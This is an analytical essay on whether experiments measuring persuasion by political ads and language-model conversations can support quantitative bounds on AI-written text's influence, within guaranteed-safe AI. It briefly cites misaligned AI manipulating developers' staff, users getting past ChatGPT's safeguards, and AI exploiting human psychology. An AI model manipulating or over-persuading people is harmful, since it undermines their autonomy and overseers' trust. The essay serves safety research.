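# Measured persuasion effects as evidence for bounding the influence of AI-written text

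## What a bound on influence would have to state

Persuasion experiments measure how far a message changes what people think or do. Researchers randomly assign some people to receive a political advertisement, a leaflet or a canvasser's pitch, give the others nothing or something unrelated, and then compare the two groups. In recent years they have also tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as persuaders. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), laboratory studies show that interacting with AI systems can measurably change people's beliefs, and that the systems often persuade at least as well as non-expert humans. Evidence from real-world settings remains limited.

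Most of this work measures how large the effect is. Whether the same measurements can support an upper limit is a harder question. Such a limit would state that text from a given AI system will influence its readers by less than a specified amount, except with a specified small probability. One research programme in AI safety needs such limits because its goal is to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees like those regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants.

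### Guaranteed-safe AI and the missing reader

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the guaranteed-safe AI programme through three components in addition to the AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the outside world. A safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a quantitative guarantee, which may be a proof that no violation can occur or an upper bound on the probability of one. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and where it cannot be exact, it should err towards including too much.

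The guarantee is the hardest part to provide. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and a bound on the probability of failure that never falls below the true value is at level 9. They object that testers can miss problems they do not look for. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

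When a system only writes text, nearly every effect that a specification might limit depends on what a reader then believes, decides or does. The world model would therefore have to describe that reader. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. They point out that whether advice is harmful depends in complicated ways on many facts about the world, so a robust formal definition would need a very detailed world model. They also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a world model used as a guardrail has to forecast social and mental consequences as well as physical ones, and that current proposals mostly concentrate on physics.

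Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by nondeterminism. The world model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, without saying which are likely, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for every behaviour on the list. This works well when the list can be short. For a reader of persuasive text, it tends to fail in one of two ways. If the list contains every reaction a person might conceivably have, the verifier will reject almost every text, because at least one listed reaction to it is harmful. If the modeller removes reactions from the list, the removals need justification, most naturally from evidence about how readers have actually reacted.

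*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tries to model the reader directly, using simulated readers for 27 debate propositions. Each simulated reader is a Bayesian network, a small graph of connected beliefs whose probabilities rise or fall with every argument. A language model acting as judge scored these readers about as human-like as real participants (81 against 80 out of 100), while ordinary language models playing the reader scored about 64. Oddly, the ordinary models shifted their beliefs more when the persuader just repeated the claim than when GPT-5 argued for it. But a simulation can seem human without accurately predicting how a particular person will respond. In a comparison with real people who had started from similar beliefs, the Bayesian reader's average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, against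 0.145 for the ordinary language model. That comparison used a single proposition, and Moore and colleagues treat the result as a pilot signal, so no verifier could base a guarantee on it.

### Measured effects in place of a model

A measured distribution of persuasive effects could substitute for a model of the reader's mind. Researchers would gather experiments on many texts and many readers as a reference class and estimate how the effects are distributed within it. They would assume exchangeability, meaning that the next text is drawn like the earlier ones, so nothing marks it out in advance as different. They would then find the effect size that a text's effect would exceed only with some small probability, and compare it with what the specification allows.

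No published proposal appears to set this argument out in full, so it is best treated as a reconstruction from several related ideas. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a purely empirical bound for self-driving cars. If a car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles under the same operating conditions. The conclusion is only probable because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of a clean run. They add that the inference can stop holding if other drivers begin to behave more aggressively around such cars, and readers may also change as they get used to AI-written text. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is closer to the subject. It reports measured effects on political opinion and rates the model's persuasion risk against preregistered thresholds, with text marginally reaching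 "medium". *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) would let a developer argue that a model is unable to manipulate the developer's staff if it consistently fails tests of manipulation. Each of these uses measurement in place of a missing theory of the mind, but none derives a bound on the effect of the next text from the spread of past effects.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the framework, is concerned with AI systems that may no longer be safe to interact with directly, partly because they might model and exploit human psychology. Yet it calls the approach unpromising for chatbots, since natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. It also calls the approach less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers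 lets those actions average out. Persuasion experiments report such averages, so a bound based on them is more likely to work for effects on large groups than for effects on one person.

In the discussion beneath the essay, one commenter asked how anybody would produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology", a model that may overstate what text can do to people but never understates it. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message of fewer than N bits and limiting the AI to N one-bit answers, but conceded that nobody knows good values for N. A page of ordinary prose carries thousands of bits, so any cautious limit would rule out using AI to write prose.

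### One small experiment

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit 1,000 people and choose 500 at random to read an AI-written essay in favour of a new tax. The other 500 read nothing. Afterwards, 52% of the first group support the tax, compared with 50% of the second.

Every participant has two potential outcomes: the answer she would give after reading the essay and the answer she would give without it. The essay's effect on her is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe that difference, because she either reads the essay or does not. Random assignment creates two groups that differ only by chance before one of them reads the essay, so the non-readers' answers can stand in for those the readers would have given without it. The difference of 2 percentage points (pp) between the groups in the share who agree with the policy estimates the average treatment effect, which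 is the essay's persuasive effect averaged over everyone in the experiment.

Chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants, is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 500 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 500) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 pp.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate, here from −4.2 to +8.2 pp. Across repeated studies, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true average effect. The essay may have had no effect, put some people off, or persuaded several times as many people as estimated. With 100,000 participants and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to +1.4 to +2.6 pp.

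If the researchers want only a ceiling, they can put the whole 5% of error on one side and report that the average effect lies below 7.2 pp. This is the simplest form of probabilistic bound. It has a size (7.2 pp) and an error rate (5%), which belongs to the procedure and not to this one result. It depends on the assumptions of random assignment, sincere answers, and readers like the ones in the experiment. It also concerns only one essay, which the researchers have already tested.

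### Four quantities

A safety specification could require a bound on the average effect of the next text, the effect of the most persuasive text, the share of readers influenced, or the probability of a rare severe outcome.

Predicting the effect of a new text requires experiments on many texts as well as many participants. An experiment with a million participants would measure the effect of the tax essay almost exactly, but it would not show how much effects vary between essays. Experiments on many texts exist for political advertising, and the average effects there are small, but a forecast for a new text has to account for both the average and the variation between texts.

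A bound on the most persuasive text differs from a bound on the typical or next text, because a system writes many texts and somebody may pick out the best. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, the model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive than professional writers' articles in aggregate, but they exceeded the human material in three of twelve instances, some of which may be luck. If each text has a 1% chance of exceeding a limit, the chance that at least one of 100 independent texts exceeds it is 63%. A limit on the next text therefore doesn't cover the most persuasive one, although a limit on the most persuasive text covers both.

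An average effect also doesn't show how many people moved, so a modest average is poor evidence that few did. In the invented experiment, the essay might have won over 2% of readers and put off nobody, or won over 12% and put off 10%. Both would produce the same 2 pp effect, but the second would mean that 22% of readers changed. Real data can look just as uneven. Moore and colleagues followed people's stated beliefs through conversations with GPT-5 and sorted the participants into two clusters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 44 people in one cluster moved towards the persuader's side by an average of 0.04, and the 40 in the other by 0.44. The mean over all 84 is about 0.23, which is typical of neither cluster. A clustering method will divide almost any sample, so the split does not establish that there are two kinds of reader. The before-and-after changes are also not individual effects, since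 some of these people might have given a different answer the second time without any conversation.

Rare, severe outcomes are the hardest to bound with this evidence. Suppose that one reader in 10,000 responds to a certain text by handing her savings to a fraudster. In an experiment with 500 readers, there is a 95% chance that nobody does so. Even if somebody did, a survey measuring average support for a tax would not detect it, because the survey records opinions rather than acts. Some experiments do record acts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) attaches real-world stakes to decisions to measure behaviour as well as belief. It covers public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Recording behaviour brings the measured outcome closer to harm, but a sample of ordinary size would probably still miss a one-in-10,000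 event.

### From uncertain theories to a bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to bound the probability of harm without knowing which description of the world is correct. It introduces the method with a committee whose members each hold a different theory. All the theories fit the available data equally well, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it can be sure of not underestimating the true probability. A majority vote may go wrong because the correct member may be in the minority.

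The theories are seldom equally credible, so Bengio and colleagues weight them by Bayes' rule: each theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under that theory. In the simpler of their two settings, the observations are independent draws from one fixed source. There, they find the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm, and use that theory's prediction as the ceiling. They prove that beyond some finite amount of data, which the proof does not specify, this ceiling is never below the true probability of harm.

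A made-up case with three theories of how readers respond to a certain text shows what the rule does.

| Theory of the readers | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all ignore the text | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Some follow it, with mild results | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| A few follow it wherever it leads | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.0020 |

Averaging over the theories gives a probability of harm of about 0.4%. The cautious rule selects the third theory and reports 20%.

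The second setting does not assume independent draws, which suits conversation better because each reply depends on what came before. One ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. The ceiling is the highest probability of harm among the theories kept. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the ceiling holds at all times. If the true theory had a prior of one in 1,000 and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.00005, so even theories with very little support are kept. A larger α of 0.05 would exclude the third theory in the table and lower the ceiling to 1%, which would be twenty times too low if that theory were true.

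Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes when a payout passes a threshold. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but winnings were small. With α near one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. For actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, the estimate was usually too low. The simulated agent also had an advantage, because the machine's hidden settings could take only 1,024 forms and the agent started with a list of all of them. The proofs require the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero, and nobody has such a list for human readers.

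Such bounds also require data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave how to generate it to future work. They also point out that a theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when somebody records it make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so observation cannot separate them. This problem is acute for opinion surveys. Two theories could predict identical survey results even though a text leads one reader in a million to disaster under the first and one in 1,000 under the second. Each further survey multiplies the weight of both theories by the same factor, so their relative odds stay where the priors put them. If the second theory began with enough weight to remain among those kept, the bound will not fall below one in 1,000, however many opinions the researchers collect.

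## Measured effects of political advertising and campaign contact

Election campaigns provide the largest set of persuasive messages with measured effects. Professionals produce these messages to win votes, and researchers have tested hundreds of them on randomly assigned voters. In almost all of these studies, the average effects are small. There is less evidence on how far a single message's effect can differ from the average, and on whether small effects in elections imply small effects elsewhere.

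### Advertisements in survey experiments

For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran the same experiment repeatedly during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and Election Day, the polling company YouGov supplied a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. Each participant watched a car insurance commercial, one of two current campaign advertisements or, in some weeks, both advertisements. They then rated the candidates and reported how they intended to vote. In all, 34,000 people took part in 59 experiments on 49 advertisements.

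On average, an advertisement moved opinion of its target candidate by 0.049 points in the intended direction on a five-point favourability scale, with a standard error of 0.020. It moved stated vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true average effect on vote choice could easily be zero.

Some of the advertisements might still have worked much better than others. A random-effects meta-analysis separates real differences between advertisements from differences due to chance. In simplified form,

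variance of the estimates = τ² + variance due to sampling,

where τ, the between-message spread, is the standard deviation of the true average effects across messages. If a set of estimates had a standard deviation of 5 pp and sampling alone would produce 4.6 pp, τ would be √(5² − 4.6²), or about 2 pp.

Coppock and colleagues estimate τ, the spread of effects across advertisements, at 0.07 points for favourability and 2 pp for vote choice. They conclude that effects vary little and that large ones are absent. But for setting an upper bound, a spread of 2 pp around an average of 0.7 pp is substantial. The estimate is also imprecise. With 250 people in each group, as in a typical week, the standard error for vote choice is about 4.5 pp before any adjustment for party and other characteristics, so τ is the small amount of variation left after subtracting a lot of noise. Tests could not reject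 the hypothesis that all 49 advertisements worked equally well (p = 0.07 for vote choice and 0.09 for favourability), but this does not show that they did.

Circumstances also made little difference. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and outside groups' advertisements worked about as well as the candidates' own. Effects in battleground states, where people see far more political advertising, were close to those elsewhere. Party mattered only among Democrats, whose favourability moved by about 0.11 points in response to pro-Democratic advertisements but hardly moved in response to pro-Republican ones. Republicans responded weakly to both.

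### Publication bias and a complete archive

Collecting published experiments would be a poor way to improve on these numbers, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish statistically significant results than null ones (publication bias). Suppose that every advertisement truly shifts vote choice by 1 pp and that each experiment has a standard error of 2 pp. An estimate is then significant only if it lies at least 3.9 pp from zero, and about 8% of experiments would produce such an estimate by chance. If only those were published, every published effect would be at least about four times the true size, and roughly one in eleven would have the wrong sign. Coppock and colleagues apply this filter to their own favourability results, which would leave four estimates in a pattern that theorists could easily have invented reasons for. One advertisement apparently backfired by almost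 half a point in May, one succeeded by more than half a point in October, and two more backfired in October.

Selection can also bias estimates downward. Campaigns pay for many experiments themselves and may keep successful ones secret so that opponents cannot copy the tactic. Missing successes lower the estimated ceiling on persuasion, whereas a filter for significance tends to raise it, which is the more cautious error.

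*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by analysing every eligible experiment that one company, Swayable, ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. Swayable shared the data regardless of the results, and the researchers were free to publish any conclusion, although four co-authors have a financial interest in the company. The archive contains 146 experiments on 617 video advertisements, with more than 500,000 respondents. Nobody chose the experiments by their outcome, so strong, weak and useless advertisements appear in the proportions in which they occurred.

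Respondents watched an advertisement or an unrelated public service video and then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Hewitt and colleagues rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 100.

| Elections | Average effect on stated vote likelihood (95% interval) | Spread τ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 pp (1.6 to 2.9) | 1.4 pp (0.9 to 2.0) |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 pp (0.9 to 1.5) | 0.5 pp (0.0 to 0.9) |
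| 2020, presidential | 0.8 pp (0.7 to 1.0) | 0.3 pp (0.1 to 0.5) |

Hewitt and colleagues report a 2018 spread of 1.42 pp in their detailed results, which they round to 1.5 pp in their discussion. The spread is about half the average effect, so an advertisement one standard deviation above the mean has roughly 50% more effect than the average one. In the presidential race, τ is far below the 2 pp that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck estimated for 2016. Most of that gap probably comes from noise in the smaller experiments, though the two teams also measured vote choice differently.

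The 2018 average is less reliable than the others. Some of that year's surveys offered "no opinion" as an answer, and people who had seen the unrelated video chose it more often, probably because they had never heard of the candidates. Leaving out the people who chose it may shift all the estimates within an experiment by the same amount, which would affect the average but not the differences between that experiment's advertisements.

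Hewitt and colleagues tested whether features that scholars and campaign consultants consider important predicted advertisements' effects in each type of election. Research assistants rated each advertisement on features such as tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and production quality. Only one pattern was consistent across 39 comparisons. In both groups of 2020 elections, "pushier" advertisements raised favourability more, but they did not reliably change vote choice. Together, the main features explained between none and about a third of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that what works depends on the situation. For instance, advertising a candidate's policies may help more or less depending on whether an opponent has just attacked them.

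Exchangeability is more plausible when no visible feature marks the next advertisement as unusually strong. But a verifier then could not screen out strong messages by inspecting them, so it would have to test each one or allow for the full spread. The archive also includes only videos that campaigns had already judged worth making and testing. Hewitt and colleagues excluded static images and plain text, so the most precise estimates of between-message spread come from a collection with no written messages.

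### Campaign contact in real elections

Survey participants watch an advertisement because researchers ask them to, and they answer questions minutes later. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects when campaigns broadcast the same advertisements to the public. In field experiments, which test this more directly, campaigns contact randomly chosen voters during an election, and researchers later survey the voters or examine local election results.

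*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. The campaigns used mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, television and online advertising. The average effects in the 40 existing experiments were as follows.

| Setting | Average effect on candidate or ballot choice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
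| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 pp | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 pp | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| Primary election | 4.51 pp | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 pp | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Kalla and Broockman's best estimate is that campaign contact in general elections persuades about one voter in 800, which they regard as effectively zero. The most optimistic reading is one in 175. They also heard of at least five more experiments with null results that nobody had written up, so publication bias is unlikely to have made the average look too small.

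The narrow interval for general elections is largely due to one mail experiment by Alan Gerber, whose own interval runs from −0.48 to 0.50 pp. If experiments are weighted by precision, his gets nearly three quarters of the total weight. The average is therefore well established. Most of the other experiments have intervals many points wide, so the data don't rule out individual messages that did considerably better.

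Evidence on personal contact was especially imprecise, so Kalla and Broockman worked with a national canvassing organisation in 2015 and 2016. In the randomised studies, the organisation recruited voters to an online survey on many subjects. Canvassers then visited them with either a persuasive script or an unrelated one, and voters in both groups who answered the door completed further surveys. The persuasive script asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then compared the candidates' records on it. Within two months of the 2016 election, the pooled effect on support for the organisation's candidates was −0.005 standard deviations, or about −0.25 pp, with a standard error of around 1 pp. Poor canvassing is unlikely to explain this result, because the same organisation had raised support for its candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary by about 11 pp.

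The evidence for ballot measures is solid, but the other exceptions are less certain. The average effect in primary elections is larger, but its interval is very wide and includes zero. The interval for early contact in general elections also includes zero, though excluding one study that tested seven kinds of advertising in a single election raises the average to 3.2 pp (1.3 to 5.0). Where researchers surveyed the same voters again, these early effects had mostly faded before election day.

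Persuasion close to a general election seems to require an unusual candidate and a lot of research into whom to contact. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an interest group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who supported abortion rights. Many of them did not know that the Republican incumbent did not consistently share their position. The mailing corrected this mistake and moved their votes by 3.9 percentage points. Kalla and Broockman warn that this and two similar results may be flukes. If the Oregon effect is real, it is seven times the upper end of the interval for late contact. An effect that large is possible because the interval is for the average message, not the best one.

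### Digital advertising and whole campaigns

Survey answers may also differ from votes. In *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) used official results from the 2018 congressional elections in Florida. They randomly assigned about half of 210 ZIP codes to receive Facebook and Instagram advertisements attacking Republicans over gun control. The advertisements changed the Democratic vote share by an estimated −0.04 pp, with a standard error of 0.85. Coppock and colleagues then combined this result with three earlier digital advertising experiments and estimated an average effect of 0.7 pp, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

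The Florida estimate averages over everyone who voted in the chosen areas, including the many who never watched the advertisements. The two videos received about 118,000 full views in areas with some 823,000 voters, so at most about 14% of voters watched to the end. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 1.6 pp. If all of that change came from this 14%, the effect on them would be about 11 pp. The experiment therefore limits the possible effect on the electorate fairly tightly, but leaves a wide range of possible effects on people who watched the advertisements.

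All of these experiments add a message to those voters already see. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed messages instead. Their study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For a random subset of each group, they replaced all political advertisements with other advertising for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. They detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, campaign contributions, opinions of the candidates or belief in the legitimacy of the election. This design tests the effect of six weeks of advertising rather than one extra exposure. However, the parties aimed most of their presidential advertisements at their own supporters, and fundraising was the most common purpose, so removing these advertisements is a weak test of whether they can change an opponent's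 mind.

A research brief from the Cato Institute gives the findings of Allcott and colleagues as upper limits. An extra $1,000 of spending for a party produced no more than 30 net votes, counting both new voters and people who switched sides. Earlier estimates for television are about 6 votes for the same amount. The null result therefore does not rule out that these digital advertisements were five times as cost-effective as television.

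The main evidence against minimal effects comes from television. In the United States, stations serve fixed groups of counties, so people in neighbouring counties can see very different amounts of political advertising. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compared such counties during the presidential campaigns of 2004 to 2012. Total advertising had almost no effect on turnout, but advertising had a positive and "economically meaningful" effect on candidates' vote shares. The advertising was not randomly assigned, so the comparison relies on the neighbouring counties being otherwise alike.

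Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate covers everything a campaign broadcasts, so it is compatible with tiny effects from single messages. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck measured the effect of one additional advertisement in a race where hundreds of thousands aired, and they accept that the total could be highly consequential if effects accumulate. Kalla and Broockman likewise allow that many effects too small for a field experiment to detect could add up, so an upper bound on the influence of one message does not bound the combined influence of many.

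### Why the effects are small, and what follows for other texts

The leading explanations rely on features of election campaigns that most other writing lacks. If they are correct, a bound based on campaign data would be too low for much AI-written text.

The explanation Kalla and Broockman emphasize most is party loyalty. In a general election, the party label tells most voters whom to support, and Americans' views on issues now match their party so closely that a campaign can offer few facts that would make them switch. The larger effects in ballot measures and primaries fit this explanation, since neither gives voters a choice between party labels. A result from North Carolina, where canvassers left leaflets about two races, also fits. The estimated effect was 0.18 standard deviations in the nonpartisan state supreme court race and 0.07 in the race for governor, though the estimates are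 too imprecise to prove a difference. Text about a savings product or a medical treatment usually has no party label, so the 3.2 pp from ballot measures is a more sensible starting point for it than the 0.13 pp from general elections, and may still be too low.

Competing messages are another likely cause. Emphasising one consideration can sway people who have heard only one side, but the influence shrinks or disappears once they have heard both, and news coverage near an election presents every side's arguments. Two campaigns cancelling each other out is a different explanation, and it fits individually randomised experiments badly because the opposing campaign does not know who received the message and cannot reply only to them. Simple saturation also fits the data badly, since most voters in the canvassing studies had received no other persuasive visit, yet the average effect was still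 about zero. A conversation with a chatbot, by contrast, often takes place in private, where nobody presents the other side unless the reader looks for a second opinion.

Voters may also already know most of what a campaign could tell them. Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day, people have come across the relevant information and retained as much of it as they care to. That would explain why contact works better early in a campaign, and why the Oregon mailing worked when it told voters something new about their senator. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020, with larger average effects in lower-level races than in the presidential race. People often consult AI systems about subjects they know little about, where prior exposure protects them least from persuasion.

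Inattention probably reduces the effect of online advertisements. In Florida, about ten people skipped the advertisements after three seconds for every one who watched to the end. Someone who has asked a question is much more likely to read the answer. But inattention cannot fully explain the lack of persuasion, because canvassers spoke to voters face to face and still failed to persuade them.

Small effects also appear outside elections. Hewitt and colleagues cite a comparison of 22 messages encouraging flu vaccination, all of which had positive effects of 1 to 3 pp. They also cite an analysis of 4,964 experiments on website design, in which the average effect was practically zero and the standard deviation was 0.043 standard units, equivalent to about 2 pp on an evenly split yes-or-no choice. Party loyalty probably doesn't explain either result, so political messages may have small effects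 partly because brief messages in general do. However, a language model can answer the reader's objections, which a website or a vaccination reminder does not do.

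## Measured effects of persuasion by language models

In most of the first experiments on persuasion by language models, in 2023 and 2024, participants read a single short text by a model such as GPT-3 or GPT-4 and then gave their opinion. The results gave little reason to think AI was unusually persuasive. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Huang and Wang found early AI systems no more persuasive on average than humans. The following year, Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors compared 24 language models and found that further increases in model size added less and less persuasiveness.

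Many of the newer experiments use conversations instead. These often move opinion by around 10 percentage points, while a political advertisement typically moves it by 1 or 2. But the newer experiments also measure different outcomes, and the gap is much smaller where researchers have tested advertisements and chatbots on the same outcome. This matters because campaign data would be of little use for bounding the influence of AI-written text if the persuader explained most of the gap.

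### Conversations about policy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they continued for seven exchanges and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

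In the average condition, the conversation moved agreement with the policy by 9.4 pp. Among people who had disagreed at the start, it moved agreement by 15.2 pp, partly because they had more room to move. These figures measure movement along the agreement scale, so a participant who goes from 30 to 40 counts towards the effect even though she still disagrees.

Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking with it. Conversation was more persuasive by 2.9 pp (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 pp (52%) for GPT-4.5, so the messages alone moved agreement by about 7 pp. The messages therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation, and the model's ability to answer objections accounts for only about a third. Smaller studies had not found an advantage for conversation, but Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants and found one with both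 models.

Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computation used for a model's initial training was associated with an extra 1.6 percentage points of persuasion (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). This trend was clearest among open models that the researchers had prepared for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had finished training by their own methods, the increase was only 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9).

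A model's size is a poor guide to how persuasive it is. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved agreement by 8.6 pp and the March 2025 version by 11.8 pp, although both were thought to be the same size. In a direct comparison the difference was 3.5 pp, slightly more than the 3.2 pp that the overall trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. Training a model specifically to persuade can also raise its effect, whereas personal information about the reader added less than 1 pp. A bound measured for one version of a model may therefore fail after an ordinary update, even one that wasn't intended to make the model more persuasive.

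### Comparisons with expert persuaders

A developer might hope to limit a model's influence to that of skilled humans, on the grounds that society already copes with theirs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested six models against several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. Half of the persuasive conversations lasted 14 minutes or more.

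| Persuader | Selection and preparation | Effect on policy agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 132 people, representative of the UK | 4.7 pp (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people, typically with about 10,000 past conversations | 6.9 pp (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Tournament winners | 87 of the best among 1,154 lay competitors | 7.2 pp (5.8 to 8.7) |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including four world champions | 8.3 pp (6.8 to 9.7) |
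| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 of the same debaters | 9.7 pp (7.7 to 11.8) |

The AI systems moved agreement by about 13.9 percentage points (pp) in the two studies with lay people and debaters. Including the canvasser study lowers their average to about 12.9 pp, which still exceeds the result for every human group.

The human persuaders in most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues for all the human groups and spent about eight paid hours researching them. For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching raised their effect by 1.0 percentage points, which could be chance (−0.5 to 2.5).

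The AI's lead was largest among people who disagreed most with the position. It was 8.7 percentage points for participants at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

These comparisons took place in text conversations, which suit language models. The debaters needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Nobody could paste in prepared text. Canvassers normally talk to people on the doorstep, where a voice and a face may help them. All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they addressed. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The experiments show that an AI can be more persuasive than the best human writers in a text conversation with a stranger. They don't establish that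 it would beat a canvasser in person, or a friend or family doctor in writing.

In a fourth study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behavior instead of opinion. Each participant received a £1 bonus after the conversation and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI persuader, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

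The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group (16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave also gave more. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers (11.3 to 18.1) is well established, but the claim that the AI was three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect might have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

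The stake was only a pound that participants had just received, so the result is weak evidence about large sums or people's own savings. The researchers also cite earlier work that found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. If this is common, a bound on changes in opinion cannot replace a bound on changes in behaviour.

### Candidates in three elections

The campaign experiments showed that policy positions are easier to move than votes. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested effects on votes before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. It randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. There were 2,306 participants in the US and, according to the news site The Doctor Will See You Now, 1,530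 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect in the United States at 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 (full preference for one candidate) to 100 (full preference for the other). The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate the AI supported. *The Doctor Will See You Now* reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after talking with the AI that supported her, while Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Donald Trump after talking with the AI that supported him.

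Lin and colleagues also asked participants whom they would choose if the election were held that day. Their estimates come from comparing people who talked with an AI supporting a candidate to people who talked with one supporting the opponent.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in the share choosing the candidate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 pp (1.8 to 4.4) |
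| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 pp (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 pp (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 pp (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 pp (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 pp (2.2 to 10.3) |

In each comparison, the two groups talked with AIs that argued for opposing candidates, so the differences between them are larger than the effect of one conversation compared with none. Changes between people's first and second answers better indicate that effect, although there is no control group to compare them with. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 pp among people who talked with the AI arguing for her, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 pp among those who talked with the AI arguing for him. In Canada, the corresponding rise for Carney was 5.0 pp.

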